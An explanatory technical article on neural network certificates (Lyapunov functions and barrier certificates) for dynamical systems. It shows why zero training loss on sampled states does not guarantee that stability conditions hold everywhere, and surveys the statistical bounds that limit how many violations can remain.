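# Why a zero training loss does not prove that a neural network satisfies a condition at every state

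## Dynamical systems, certificates and the training loss

A neural certificate is a neural network used to prove something about how a system behaves over time, such as that a robot settles at its target or that a satellite keeps its distance from another. The network assigns a number to every state the system can be in. If those numbers satisfy certain inequalities at every state, a theorem guarantees that the system is stable or safe. Engineers train the network by evaluating the inequalities at a finite set of sampled states and adjusting the weights until the violations there disappear. Because the states form a continuum, the samples cannot include all of them. The training loss can therefore reach zero while an inequality still fails at a state between the samples, in which case the theorem does not apply.

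### States, dynamics and stability

The usual first example is the inverted pendulum, a pole with a motor at its lower end that has to balance upright. Two numbers describe it at any moment, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity θ′, and together they make up its state x = (θ, θ′). The state space is the set of all states the system can be in, here a region of the plane. The dynamics are the rule x′ = f(x) that fixes how the state changes over time. For the pendulum, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, start from the equation

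mℓ²θ″ = mgℓ sin θ − βθ′ + u

where m is the mass, ℓ the length of the pole, g the gravitational acceleration, β the friction and u the torque from the motor. A controller is a function that chooses u from the current state. Once it is in place the right-hand side depends on the state alone, and f describes pendulum and controller together.

The pendulum does not move when it is upright and at rest (x = 0), so f(0) = 0 and this state is an equilibrium. With the motor off, the equilibrium is unstable, because the gravity term has the same sign as θ and pushes the pole further in the direction it already leans. The controller has to make the equilibrium asymptotically stable. This means that for any distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever and converges to it over time.

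The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges. Richards and colleagues cap the torque of their pendulum's motor, which limits this region because past a certain angle the pole falls and the motor cannot bring it back. Simulation can map the region roughly, but each run tests one starting state for a finite time, and there are infinitely many starting states.

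### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

The way around simulation goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's doctoral dissertation of 1892. Look for a function V that assigns an energy-like number to each state and satisfies three conditions on a region D around the equilibrium:

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in D

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x in D

The expression in the last line is the Lie derivative of V. The gradient ∇V gives the slope of V in each direction, f(x) gives the direction and speed of the system's motion, and their product is the rate at which V changes along that motion. A function that meets all three conditions is a Lyapunov function, and its existence proves asymptotic stability.

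V is like a bowl over the state space, with its lowest point at the equilibrium. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) suggests lifting a trajectory onto this surface and watching it run downhill. Suppose c is low enough that the set of states with V(x) ≤ c is bounded and lies wholly inside D. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave, because V would have to rise above c, and V only decreases along the trajectory. V also cannot level off at a positive value. Between that value and c the Lie derivative is negative everywhere, and a continuous negative function on a closed and bounded set stays below some fixed negative number. V would therefore keep falling at a minimum rate and eventually drop below that value. So V tends to zero, and the state tends to the equilibrium, the only place where V is zero. This argument uses only the values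 of ∇V and f at each state, so it does not require solving for any trajectory.

The level set is a certified part of the region of attraction. The whole of D need not belong to that region, because a trajectory that starts near the edge of D can leave D while V is still decreasing, and the conditions are not guaranteed to hold outside D.

Physical energy, the natural first guess for V, fails the strict inequality even for a pendulum that hangs down with friction. The pendulum's mechanical energy changes at the rate −βθ′², which is zero whenever the pendulum pauses at the top of a swing, even though the pendulum eventually comes to rest. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, gives a weaker theorem that covers this case. If the Lie derivative is never positive, trajectories stay near the equilibrium, but that condition alone does not imply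 that they converge to it.

A barrier certificate proves safety by a related argument. Let h be a function that is zero or negative at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe one (some papers reverse the sign), and let C be the set where h(x) ≤ 0. Dawson and colleagues require that ∇h(x)·f(x) ≤ −α(h(x)) at every state, where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Commonly, α(h(x)) is a positive constant times h(x). On the boundary of C, where h is zero, the condition means that h cannot increase, so a trajectory that starts inside C never reaches an unsafe state. The survey's example is a satellite that must stay far enough from a target to avoid collision and close enough to observe it. Every Lyapunov function V also supplies barrier certificates, because V − c is one whenever trajectories cannot leave the set where V(x) ≤ c.

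### Why use a neural network for V

Finding a Lyapunov function V is a separate problem from checking a given one. Converse theorems from the mid-twentieth century establish that every stable system has a Lyapunov function, but they give little help in finding it (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013, *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*). For stable linear dynamics, a quadratic V always exists and standard software computes it. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) notes that there is no general method for constructing V for nonlinear dynamics. Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that even deciding whether a cubic system is stable is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is very unlikely.

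Before neural networks, the most popular automatic approach was to look for a polynomial V. The sum-of-squares method requires both V and the negative of its Lie derivative to be sums of squared polynomials, which guarantees that neither is ever negative. Once the degree is fixed, convex optimisation can search for such a V efficiently. The method works only for polynomial dynamics and scales badly with dimension. It can also miss a polynomial Lyapunov function that exists. Ahmadi and Parrilo give an example of a system that has one of a given degree but no sum-of-squares Lyapunov function of that degree.

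Sometimes there is no polynomial to find. Take the system

x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y

for which *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the Lyapunov function V = log(1 + x²) + y². Its Lie derivative works out to −2(y² − sy + s), where s stands for x²/(1 + x²) and always lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is positive everywhere except at the origin, because as a quadratic in y it has the discriminant s² − 4s, which is negative for every s strictly between 0 and 1, and when s = 0 only y² remains. Two lines of algebra thus settle the inequality at every state of an infinite plane.

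No polynomial can replace the logarithm here. A solution that starts at x = 1, y = k reaches y = 1 at time log k, when x has grown to e^(k−1)/k. For k = 10, it moves from (1, 10) to about (810, 1) before turning back to the origin. The value of a polynomial V grows like some power of k at the first point and exponentially in k at the second, so for large k, V would have to increase along the solution. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) also proves non-existence by comparing the candidate's values at two points.

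Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, cite results like this one as a reason to prefer neural networks. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the system above is only known to lack a polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) notes that systems of this kind can still have a quadratic one near the origin. Abate and colleagues certify this system inside a circle of radius 100 with a network of two hidden neurons that square their inputs, which makes the network a quadratic polynomial.

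A newer counterexample holds even on small regions, and it also applies to many neural networks. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2026) constructs a stable cubic system in two variables whose trajectories circle the origin and swing outward twice in every turn. The system has no polynomial Lyapunov function, and no real-analytic one on any neighbourhood of the origin (a real-analytic function equals its Taylor series around each point). Networks with the common tanh activation are real-analytic, so none of them can meet the strict conditions right up to the origin of this system. Chang and colleagues exclude a tiny ball around the equilibrium from their check, and the impossibility result does not apply to the states outside such a ball.

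The better case for networks is practical. Both polynomials and networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, as Dawson and colleagues concede, but their parameter counts grow differently. A polynomial of degree 6 in 10 variables has 8,008 coefficients, while a network's first layer of 64 units has 640 weights for the same 10 variables. A network also needs no template from the user and works with dynamics that are not polynomial, such as the sine in the pendulum's equation.

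*Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) argues that a mathematician can hardly tell from inspecting a trained network whether it satisfies the condition on the whole space, and proposes using a transformer to produce explicit formulas instead. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) lists other ways to find a formula, including reinforcement learning and distilling equations from a trained network.

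### From Prokhorov to Chang

Researchers proposed using neural networks to find certificates before the deep-learning boom. Dawson and colleagues credit the first proposal to Prokhorov, who described a special-purpose network called the Lyapunov Machine in 1994. Prokhorov used neural networks as a model of computation rather than to approximate a function, so the approach did not scale. In 2005, Serpen first framed the search for a certificate as minimising a loss. Neither demonstrated a learned certificate. Noroozi and others did so in 2008 for systems with two and three state variables, but little work followed until the mid-2010s.

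Richards and colleagues revived the idea in 2018 for a simulated pendulum with a given controller. They built the network so that V is positive away from the equilibrium whatever its weights, and trained it to separate states that return to the equilibrium from states that do not, with a penalty wherever V failed to decrease. In a method first presented in 2019, Chang and colleagues trained the controller and V together. They checked each candidate with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over the real numbers has a solution, and trained again on any violations it found. On the pendulum, they used 500 samples and proved that the inequalities hold within distance 6 of the equilibrium. The sum-of-squares method gave an elliptical region of attraction measuring 1.75 by 1.2. The two results are not directly comparable, because only a level set of V inside the first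 region counts as a region of attraction.

### The training loss

Chang and colleagues turn the three Lyapunov conditions into one number to minimise. Given N sampled states x₁ to x_N, their loss is

L_N = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)²

The first term in the bracket is zero if V is not negative at the sample, and otherwise equals how far V is below zero. The second is zero if V is not rising there, and otherwise equals its rate of increase. The last term, outside the sum, pulls V towards zero at the equilibrium. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of V and the parameters of the controller to reduce the total. The samples need no labels, because the formula computes each state's penalty from V and f. The formula also needs the gradient of V, so Chang and colleagues use smooth tanh units instead of ReLU, whose graph has a kink.

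This is the empirical loss, the average violation over the sampled states. The population loss replaces the average with an expectation over the whole distribution ρ from which the samples come:

L_ρ = E_{x∼ρ} [ max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x)·f(x)) ] + V(0)²

For a fixed network, the empirical loss (which Chang and colleagues call the empirical Lyapunov risk) is an unbiased estimate of the population loss (the Lyapunov risk). Both are averages, but the theorem requires the condition to hold at every state. Chang and colleagues therefore write the design problem with a maximum over all states in D instead of an average, and remark that estimating the violations is not enough. The maximum and the average can differ greatly even on the samples themselves. If V rises at a rate of 0.2 at one sample out of 500 and there are no other violations, the maximum is 0.2 and the empirical loss is 0.0004.

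A true Lyapunov function always has zero loss, in both versions, but a function with zero loss need not be a Lyapunov function. For example, if V is zero everywhere, it is never negative, never rises and vanishes at the equilibrium. Its loss is therefore zero on any set of samples and on the whole distribution, whether or not the dynamics are stable. This happens because the theorem requires strict inequalities, while the loss penalises only violations of their non-strict versions.

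Abate and colleagues use a variant that rules out this degenerate answer. For each sample s they add up

LR(∇V(s)·f(s) + ε) + LR(−V(s) + ε)

where ε is a small positive offset and LR is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small constant a. A sample now escapes penalty only if V is at least ε and its Lie derivative at most −ε, so each condition has to hold with a margin. The zero function pays 2ε at every sample. Because of the leak, samples that satisfy the conditions contribute negative amounts and the total can fall below zero; the counterpart of zero loss here is that no sample violates a condition. The margin cannot hold everywhere, though. V and its Lie derivative both shrink to nothing at the equilibrium, so any sample close enough to it incurs a penalty however good V is. The third condition needs no term, since the network has no additive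 constants and its output at the origin is zero by construction.

The training loss for a barrier certificate h likewise has one penalty for positive h at safe samples, one for negative h at unsafe samples and one for violating the derivative condition. Dawson and colleagues write the general loss as a weighted sum of such penalties and warn that zero empirical loss does not make a certificate valid.

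That warning would hardly matter in most of machine learning. An image classifier that mislabels two pictures in a hundred is still useful, and its test error indicates roughly how useful. A certificate, however, is valuable because of a theorem that requires a condition to hold at every state, so a single exception makes the theorem inapplicable. At the exceptional state V may rise, and a trajectory passing through it may leave the level set that was supposed to contain it, so the proof of convergence fails. The pendulum may still be stable, but the certificate does not prove it. An engineer who knew where the exception was could often recover the result by using a smaller level set that excludes it, but the empirical loss gives no information about states that training never sampled.

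## Why zero loss on samples leaves room for violations

Zero training loss does not prove that a network satisfies the theorem's conditions at every state, for two reasons. First, the loss formula can be weaker than those conditions, in which case even zero loss at every state would not prove that they hold. Second, training evaluates the formula only at the samples, so the conditions can fail between samples even if the formula is strong enough.

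### When the loss is zero at every state

In the extreme case, V = 0 has zero loss for any dynamics. Chang and colleagues prove that every Lyapunov function has zero population loss, but they do not claim the converse.

A population loss of zero implies that V rises at no state, provided that V is smooth, the dynamics are continuous and the sampling distribution gives every part of the region some probability. If V rose at one state, continuity would make it rise throughout a small ball around that state, and the ball would add a positive amount to the average loss. But the theorem needs V to fall everywhere except at the equilibrium, and a state where V neither rises nor falls adds nothing to the loss.

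Take the system x′ = −x(x − 0.5)² on the interval from −1 to 1, with V = x² as the candidate. V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and its Lie derivative is

2x · (−x(x − 0.5)²) = −2x²(x − 0.5)²

which is never positive. The loss is therefore zero at every state. Yet x′ is also zero at x = 0.5, so the system has a second equilibrium there. A system that starts above 0.5 drifts down towards 0.5 and never gets past it. A quarter of the interval lies outside the region of attraction of the origin.

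More samples would not help, because even a sample at exactly 0.5 adds max(0, 0) = 0 to the loss, so gradient descent makes no correction for it. A different V would not help either, because the Lie derivative is the product of the gradient of V with f, and f is zero at that state. V = x² is a valid certificate on any interval |x| ≤ r with r below 0.5, but the loss does not show where that limit is.

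When training adjusts the controller as well as V, it can create such equilibria. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers the candidate V = x² + sin²(πx). To the right of the origin, V rises to a local maximum near x = 0.56, falls to a local minimum near 0.90 and then rises again. The loss rewards a controller for moving the state in the direction that decreases V. If the state starts to the right of the maximum, a controller that does this perfectly brings the system to rest at the minimum near 0.90, where the Lie derivative and the penalty are both zero.

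In an experiment designed to provoke this failure, Zhong and colleagues used an existing method to train a controller for a system with two state variables. V decreased along simulated trajectories, but the trajectories did not converge to the origin. The same method succeeded once they replaced the network for V with one whose gradient vanishes only at the origin, whatever its weights. This architecture removes the hollows, but zero loss still does not guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold. For example, the gradient of x² vanishes only at the origin, yet x² has zero loss on the system with the second equilibrium at 0.5.

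The theorem also assumes that f(0) = 0, and the loss has no term for this assumption. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found a violation in the published code of Chang and colleagues. In one example, a vehicle follows a circular path, which requires a constant steering input even when the vehicle is exactly on course. The controller in the code has no additive constants, so its output at the origin is always zero, and the origin is not an equilibrium of the controlled vehicle. The pendulum result is unaffected because the pendulum needs no torque when it is upright and at rest.

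Adding a margin that grows with distance from the equilibrium lets the loss enforce the strict inequality rather than the non-strict one. *Lyapunov-Net* (2021) uses a network that is positive away from the origin by construction, and penalises every state at which the Lie derivative exceeds −γ‖x‖, where γ is a positive constant and ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. If this loss is zero over the whole domain, V is a Lyapunov function. The second equilibrium at 0.5 would now incur a penalty of 0.5γ. In practice, the paper imposes the conditions only outside a small ball around the origin, and concludes that trajectories end up near the equilibrium.

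*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) requires V to be at least ε‖x‖², so the zero function incurs a loss of ε‖x‖² at every sample. Near the equilibrium, this margin shrinks as fast as a quadratic V does, so it avoids the problem with the constant offset used by Abate and colleagues. A large ε requires aggressive control actions and can make training diverge, while a small ε leaves the controlled system sluggish.

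### A network that satisfies every sample and fails between them

Suppose now that the formula is right. The simplest stable system is x′ = −x, in which the state shrinks exponentially towards zero from any starting point. On the interval from −1 to 1, consider the candidate

V(x) = x² + c(1 − cos 20πx), with c = 0.05

This is a small neural network with two hidden units, one that squares its input and one that applies a cosine. V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. Its Lie derivative is

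−x · (2x + 20πc sin 20πx) = −2x² − πx sin 20πx

Let the training samples be the twenty nonzero multiples of 0.1 in the interval. At each sample, 20πx is a multiple of 2π, so the sine is zero and the Lie derivative is −2x², which is negative. V equals x² there, so it is positive. No sample violates a condition, so the loss is exactly zero.

At x = 0.575 the sine is −1, and the Lie derivative is −0.66 + 1.81, or about +1.15. On a trajectory that starts at x = 0.6, V rises from 0.36 to about 0.40 by the time the state reaches 0.55, so the trajectory has left the level set V ≤ 0.36 that was supposed to contain it. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring multiples of 0.1. In total, V rises on about 39% of the interval.

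Requiring a margin would not have prevented this. At every sample, V is exactly x² and its Lie derivative is exactly −2x², so the candidate also satisfies the stricter requirements that V be at least x² and its Lie derivative at most −x². The loss for these stricter requirements is therefore also zero.

Even a small ripple can cause violations if it is steep enough. The ripple's slope here reaches 20πc = π, while the slope of the parabola never exceeds 2 on this interval. A ripple a hundred times finer and a hundred times lower has the same maximum slope. V would then differ from x² by at most 0.001 and look like a plain parabola when plotted, but it would still rise along trajectories on roughly two fifths of the interval. This is possible because the Lie derivative depends on the gradient of V, and close agreement in values does not limit the gradient between samples.

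The example relies on the samples forming a grid that matches the ripple. Twenty random samples would almost certainly reveal the violations, because each has a 39% chance of landing on one. The chance that all twenty miss is 0.61 to the power 20, about one in 20,000. A finer grid would also reveal this particular ripple, but for any grid spacing h, the ripple 1 − cos(2πx/h) is zero at every grid point. Grids are used in practice, and Zhong and colleagues describe one method that trains the controller and V on a finite grid over the state space, with good empirical results. Gradient descent is unlikely to arrive at a ripple aligned with the grid by accident, so the example shows only that violations are possible at zero loss, not that they are common.

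### How often random samples miss a violation set

Random sampling works well against violations that cover a large part of the domain and poorly against small ones. Let the violation set, the set of states at which a given network breaks a condition, take up a share p of the domain's volume. A state drawn uniformly at random misses it with probability 1 − p. If the N samples are independent, the chance that all of them miss is

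(1 − p)^N

Chang and colleagues used 500 samples for the pendulum and 1,000 for the ducted fan, a model of a hovering aircraft with six state variables. Dawson and colleagues used 10,000 for their pendulum. With these sample sizes the formula gives:

| Violation set | Share p | Samples N | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of the domain | 0.001 | 500 | 0.61 |
| A thousandth of the domain | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
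| A square a tenth as wide as a two-dimensional domain | 0.01 | 500 | 0.007 |
| A cube a tenth as wide as a six-dimensional domain | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

The regions in the last two rows have the same relative width, a tenth of the domain in each direction. 500 samples in the plane will almost certainly include a point in the square, but a thousand samples in six dimensions will almost certainly miss the cube, because it fills only a millionth of the volume. For a 95% chance of at least one sample in a region that fills a fraction p of the domain, you need about 3/p samples, which is 3,000 for a thousandth of the domain and three million for the cube.

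A violation can be harmful even if it occupies a small share of the volume. Trajectories of a stable system gather around the equilibrium, so many that start far away can pass through a cube close to it.

Uniform sampling can also put most of the training states outside the region that the certificate covers. Li and colleagues trained a controller for the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole and has four state variables. The region of attraction they found filled less than 1% of the training domain, so fewer than ten of 1,000 uniform samples would on average have fallen inside it. They therefore choose their training states with a search that places some inside the estimated region and some outside.

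### Why a fitted network needs more care than a fixed one

The formula (1 − p)^N applies to a network whose weights were fixed before the samples were drawn. In training, the samples are drawn first, and gradient descent then changes the weights of V until any violation at a sample has disappeared or moved elsewhere. Once the loss is zero, the training samples are certain to miss the remaining violation set, whatever its size.

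This selection matters even with few candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 networks, each with violations on 1% of the domain. Each has a probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, of showing no violation at 500 random samples. On average, six or seven of the 1,000 will show none, and a search for zero loss will pick one of them. Gradient descent has far more candidates because it chooses from a continuum of weights. The simple formula applies again to samples drawn after training, and generalisation bounds correct for the selection when only the training samples are available.

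In the worst case, the derivative condition may fail almost everywhere even when the empirical loss is zero. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) warn of this in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, where they train networks as barrier certificates. For x′ = −x, a smoothed sawtooth V has this property. It rises steeply away from the origin in a narrow band around each sample and slopes gently back down between the bands, so its Lie derivative is negative at every sample but positive at nearly every other state.

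Trained networks seldom look like that. Chang and colleagues were surprised by how quickly tanh networks trained with stochastic gradient descent produced Lyapunov functions that generalised beyond the samples. They still checked every candidate with a solver.

### Trajectory tests against a search for violations

An ablation by Li and colleagues shows how far a trained network can be from a valid certificate while appearing to work. An ablation is an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Their training has two stages. The first fits a controller and V to Vladimir Zubov's equation, whose solution determines the exact region of attraction. The second searches for counterexamples, which are states where the candidate violates a condition, and trains on them. In one arm of the ablation, they stopped training after the first stage.

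They then applied three tests:

- The trajectory test simulates the system from random starting states inside a level set of V and records whether it converges.
- PGD search (projected gradient descent) starts from sampled states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, in the hope of reaching a counterexample.
- Formal verification uses a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the Lie derivative and tries to prove the condition at every state between two level sets.

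After the first stage alone, the cartpole and a six-dimensional model of a drone flying in a vertical plane passed the trajectory test in every run, but the PGD search found a counterexample for both every time. The cartpole also failed formal verification in every run, because one genuine counterexample rules out a proof. It passed all three tests in every run with both stages, but passed none of them with only the second stage.

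Li and colleagues trained each method five times in their main comparison, so a score of 100% in these figures probably represents a handful of runs. The first stage minimises squared errors in Zubov's equation rather than the loss of Chang and colleagues, and there is no report that it reached zero, so the ablation does not directly show that violations can remain at zero loss. It does show that random tests can find no fault with a system even when a directed search finds one in its certificate every time.

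A simulated trajectory can pass the trajectory test by converging even if V rises at some states along the way. PGD search checks the Lie derivative directly and uses gradients to move towards violations, so it can reach a small violation set that random samples would almost never hit. Li and colleagues saw the same disagreement on their hardest example, a drone with twelve state variables. More than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer PGD searches often found counterexamples, even after prolonged retraining.

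### An invalid certificate for a stable system

None of these counterexamples shows that a system is unstable, because the theorem does not apply when V fails its conditions. The system x′ = −x converges from every starting point, even though the rippled candidate fails on 39% of the interval. Removing the ripple leaves V = x², which is a valid Lyapunov function.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, give a two-dimensional example of the same situation. Their system, x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, is the stable one that has a logarithmic Lyapunov function but no polynomial one on the whole plane. Their candidate function V is a ReLU network with eight hidden neurons, defined on the square from −10 to 10 in each variable. The network divides the square into sixteen regions, and the graph of V over each region is a tilted plane. V violates at least one condition in ten of the regions,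 sometimes because it is not positive and sometimes because it does not decrease. Trajectories still converge to the origin, so the violations are faults in the candidate and not signs of instability. Yarbrough and colleagues use these counterexamples to train the network further.

Every stable system has some Lyapunov function, so an engineer with an invalid candidate can reasonably look for another. Even if a search provably fails, the engineer learns little about the system. Dawson and colleagues describe an older method that builds V from a fixed list of simple functions and finds the coefficients by linear programming. They write that if no coefficients satisfy the conditions at the sampled states, one can conclude only that the list was unsuitable.

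We do learn something about the system from a counterexample when every possible V would fail at the same place. This happens at x = 0.5 in the earlier example, because f is zero there and a system that starts at 0.5 never reaches the origin. Evaluating f at the counterexample is enough to recognise this case. A closed orbit also rules out every V, since V would have to return to its starting value after each circuit and so could not decrease all the way round. Both conclusions follow from the dynamics and do not depend on the candidate V.

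Wang and colleagues point out that a failure to verify a certificate does not invalidate it. Their verifier is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but not complete, meaning that it cannot settle every case. It computes bounds on the network and its gradient over small boxes of states, and these bounds are wider than the true range of values. When a bound does not exclude a violation, the box may contain one or the bound may be too loose. The certificate is invalid only if direct evaluation confirms a violation at some state.

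## What zero loss supports statistically

Zero loss on random samples is still evidence about unsampled states. Statistical learning theory gives an upper bound on the size of the violation set from this evidence, even though the network was trained on those same samples.

### Why zero violations give a fast rate

If a network is fixed before the samples are drawn, and each sample has probability p of being a violation, the chance that none of n samples is a violation is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This chance is below δ when p is greater than ln(1/δ)/n. An engineer who sees no violation in n samples can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that p is at most ln(1/δ)/n. For 500 samples and 95% confidence, this limit is 0.6%.

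A violation rate p well above zero is harder to measure. The fraction of violations among n samples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), so for p = 0.1, a hundred times as many samples make the estimate ten times as precise. If no sample violates the condition, a hundred times as many samples lower the upper limit on p by a factor of a hundred. Learning theorists call this 1/n scaling a fast rate, compared with the usual 1/√n.

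If training chooses among M candidates after seeing the samples, the chance that any candidate with a violation probability above p passes all n samples is at most M(1 − p)^n. The limit on the violation probability then rises to (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n. In the earlier example of 1,000 networks and 500 samples, the limit is 2.0%, roughly three times what it would be without selection, which is a modest increase for a choice among 1,000 networks.

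Real weights vary continuously, so M is infinite, but with a margin, a finite grid of networks can represent all of them. Two networks with nearly the same weights have nearly the same Lie derivative at every state, so if one satisfies the condition with margin γ at a sample, its close neighbours also satisfy it there. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights k, so its logarithm grows in proportion to k, which gives a limit of order k/n.

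### A bound for certificates learned from trajectories

Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, prove a bound of this kind in which each sample is a whole trajectory. They draw n starting states independently from a distribution D, record the trajectory from each, and look for a V that satisfies

∇V(x)·x′ + α(V(x)) ≤ −γ

at every point of every recorded trajectory. As in the barrier condition, α is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0. A new trajectory counts as a failure if the left-hand side is positive anywhere along it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, any V that meets the requirement has a failure probability of at most

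C · [ k(log n)³/(γ²n) + log(log(B/γ)/δ)/n ]

Here B is an upper bound on the size of the left-hand side, and C combines a universal constant with bounds on the weights and on how strongly V and its gradient depend on them. The factor 1/γ² arises because Boffi and colleagues quantify the richness of the class of networks by its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks in the class can match random signs.

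The bound is infinite when the margin γ is 0, and the loss of Chang and colleagues has no margin. Zero loss therefore supports this conclusion only if the loss also penalises samples that satisfy the condition by less than a positive margin.

The theorem has other assumptions:

- All trajectories stay in a bounded set.
- The weights are bounded, and V is twice continuously differentiable in the state and the weights, which allows tanh units but not ReLU.
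- The time derivative along each trajectory is exact, although the experiments compute it numerically.
- Some V in the class achieves the margin on every sampled trajectory.

The last assumption limits which trajectories can be used to learn a Lyapunov function. The left-hand side is zero at the equilibrium, so a trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to it cannot keep a fixed margin. The problem has a solution only if the recorded trajectories stop short of the equilibrium.

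The bound is more useful as evidence that learning works in principle than as a source of practical numbers. For a network with 1,000 parameters and γ = 0.1, it takes ten million trajectories to bring the ratio k/(γ²n) down to 1%, and that ignores the logarithms and the unspecified constant. In their experiments, Boffi and colleagues instead test the trained certificate on fresh trajectories, for which the simple reasoning about a fixed network is valid.

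One experiment uses a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot that receives a random push and returns to standing under a hand-tuned controller. The experiment trained V on 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The median upper limit on the failure rate over 30 trials was 1.11%, at 99% confidence. Ten thousand trajectories without a failure would have given a limit of about 0.05%, so a typical V did fail on some of them. Setting aside a tenth of the training data for the test instead gave a limit of 1.99%. For a system with six state variables and 4,000 training trajectories, the limit was 5.85%. The certificate there was a contraction metric, which is related to a Lyapunov function and proves that trajectories converge to each other.

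### From a small violation set to a condition at every state

Lyapunov's theorem requires its condition to hold at every state, so a low failure rate is not enough to apply it. Boffi and colleagues derive a condition that holds at every state outside a ball around the equilibrium, but they also have to assume that the dynamics are incrementally stable. This means that two trajectories that start a distance s apart are at most β(s, t) apart at time t, where β is zero at s = 0, increases with s, and never increases with t.

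Let X be the set of starting states, in d dimensions. Suppose that the inequality ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −λV(x), for some λ > 0, fails somewhere along the trajectory for at most a share ε of the starting states by volume. These bad starting states cannot fill a ball with a radius greater than

r = (ε · vol(X) / vol(unit ball))^(1/d)

Every starting state at least r from the edge of X therefore has a good starting state within a distance of about r. The two trajectories stay within β(r, 0) of each other. Since V and its Lie derivative have bounded slopes, neither can change much over that distance, and along the first trajectory

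∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −λV(x) + K·β(r, 0)

where K combines the two slope bounds. If V(x) is at least μ‖x‖² for some μ > 0, then the first term outweighs the second far enough from the equilibrium. For any η between 0 and 1, the weaker condition ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −(1 − η)λV(x) holds at every state on these trajectories whose distance from the equilibrium is at least √(K·β(r, 0)/(ηλμ)).

The original violations may remain, but the slope bounds keep them too small to break the weaker condition outside the ball. Boffi and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier work by Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky on almost-Lyapunov functions, which decrease everywhere except on a small set. Incremental stability makes the newer proof much simpler and its constants explicit.

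The exponent 1/d weakens the result quickly as the dimension grows. Take a cube of side 2 centred on the equilibrium as the set of starting states:

| Dimensions | r for ε = 0.001 | Share of the cube at least r from its edge | ε needed for r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.036 | 93% | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 2% | 0.00000008 |
| 12 | 1.10 | none | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In six dimensions, a violation set that fills a thousandth of the cube could be a ball reaching almost halfway from the centre to a face. In twelve dimensions, the radius r of a ball filling the same fraction exceeds the half-width of the cube, so no starting state is far enough from the edge for the theorem to apply. The number of trajectories required also grows with dimension. To shrink the excluded ball around the equilibrium to radius ζ, Boffi and colleagues need on the order of k·ζ^(−2d) trajectories, which is a trillion times k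 for ζ = 0.1 in six dimensions.

Incremental stability is also a strong assumption. If β shrinks to zero over time and X contains the equilibrium, one of the two trajectories can be the equilibrium, and every other trajectory must converge to it. The assumption then already implies the stability that V was supposed to prove, so the theorem mainly gives information about the quality of V.

### The scenario approach

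The scenario approach from control engineering is a second way to bound violations at unseen samples, and its bound has explicit constants. It replaces a condition on every state with the same condition at N random states, then solves the resulting optimisation problem, which must be convex in its m decision variables.

Convexity helps because at most m of the sampled constraints determine the solution. For example, in a linear problem with two variables, the optimum is a corner where two lines meet, and removing any other line leaves it in place. If one more state is drawn, the solution violates the constraint there only if that state would have been one of the determining samples. All N + 1 samples are interchangeable, so the probability of this is at most m/(N + 1).

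That is an average over draws. For a statement with confidence 1 − δ, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give the theorem of Campi and Garatti. The violation probability is at most ε if N is large enough that

Σᵢ₌₀^(m−1) (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ

For m = 1 the left-hand side is (1 − ε)^N, the formula for a fixed network. A simpler condition that also suffices is

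N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

With 66 variables, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this requires about 141,000 samples. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ to one in a billion raises the number to only 173,000. Reducing ε has a much larger effect. Because N is proportional to 1/ε, halving ε doubles the number of samples. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula.

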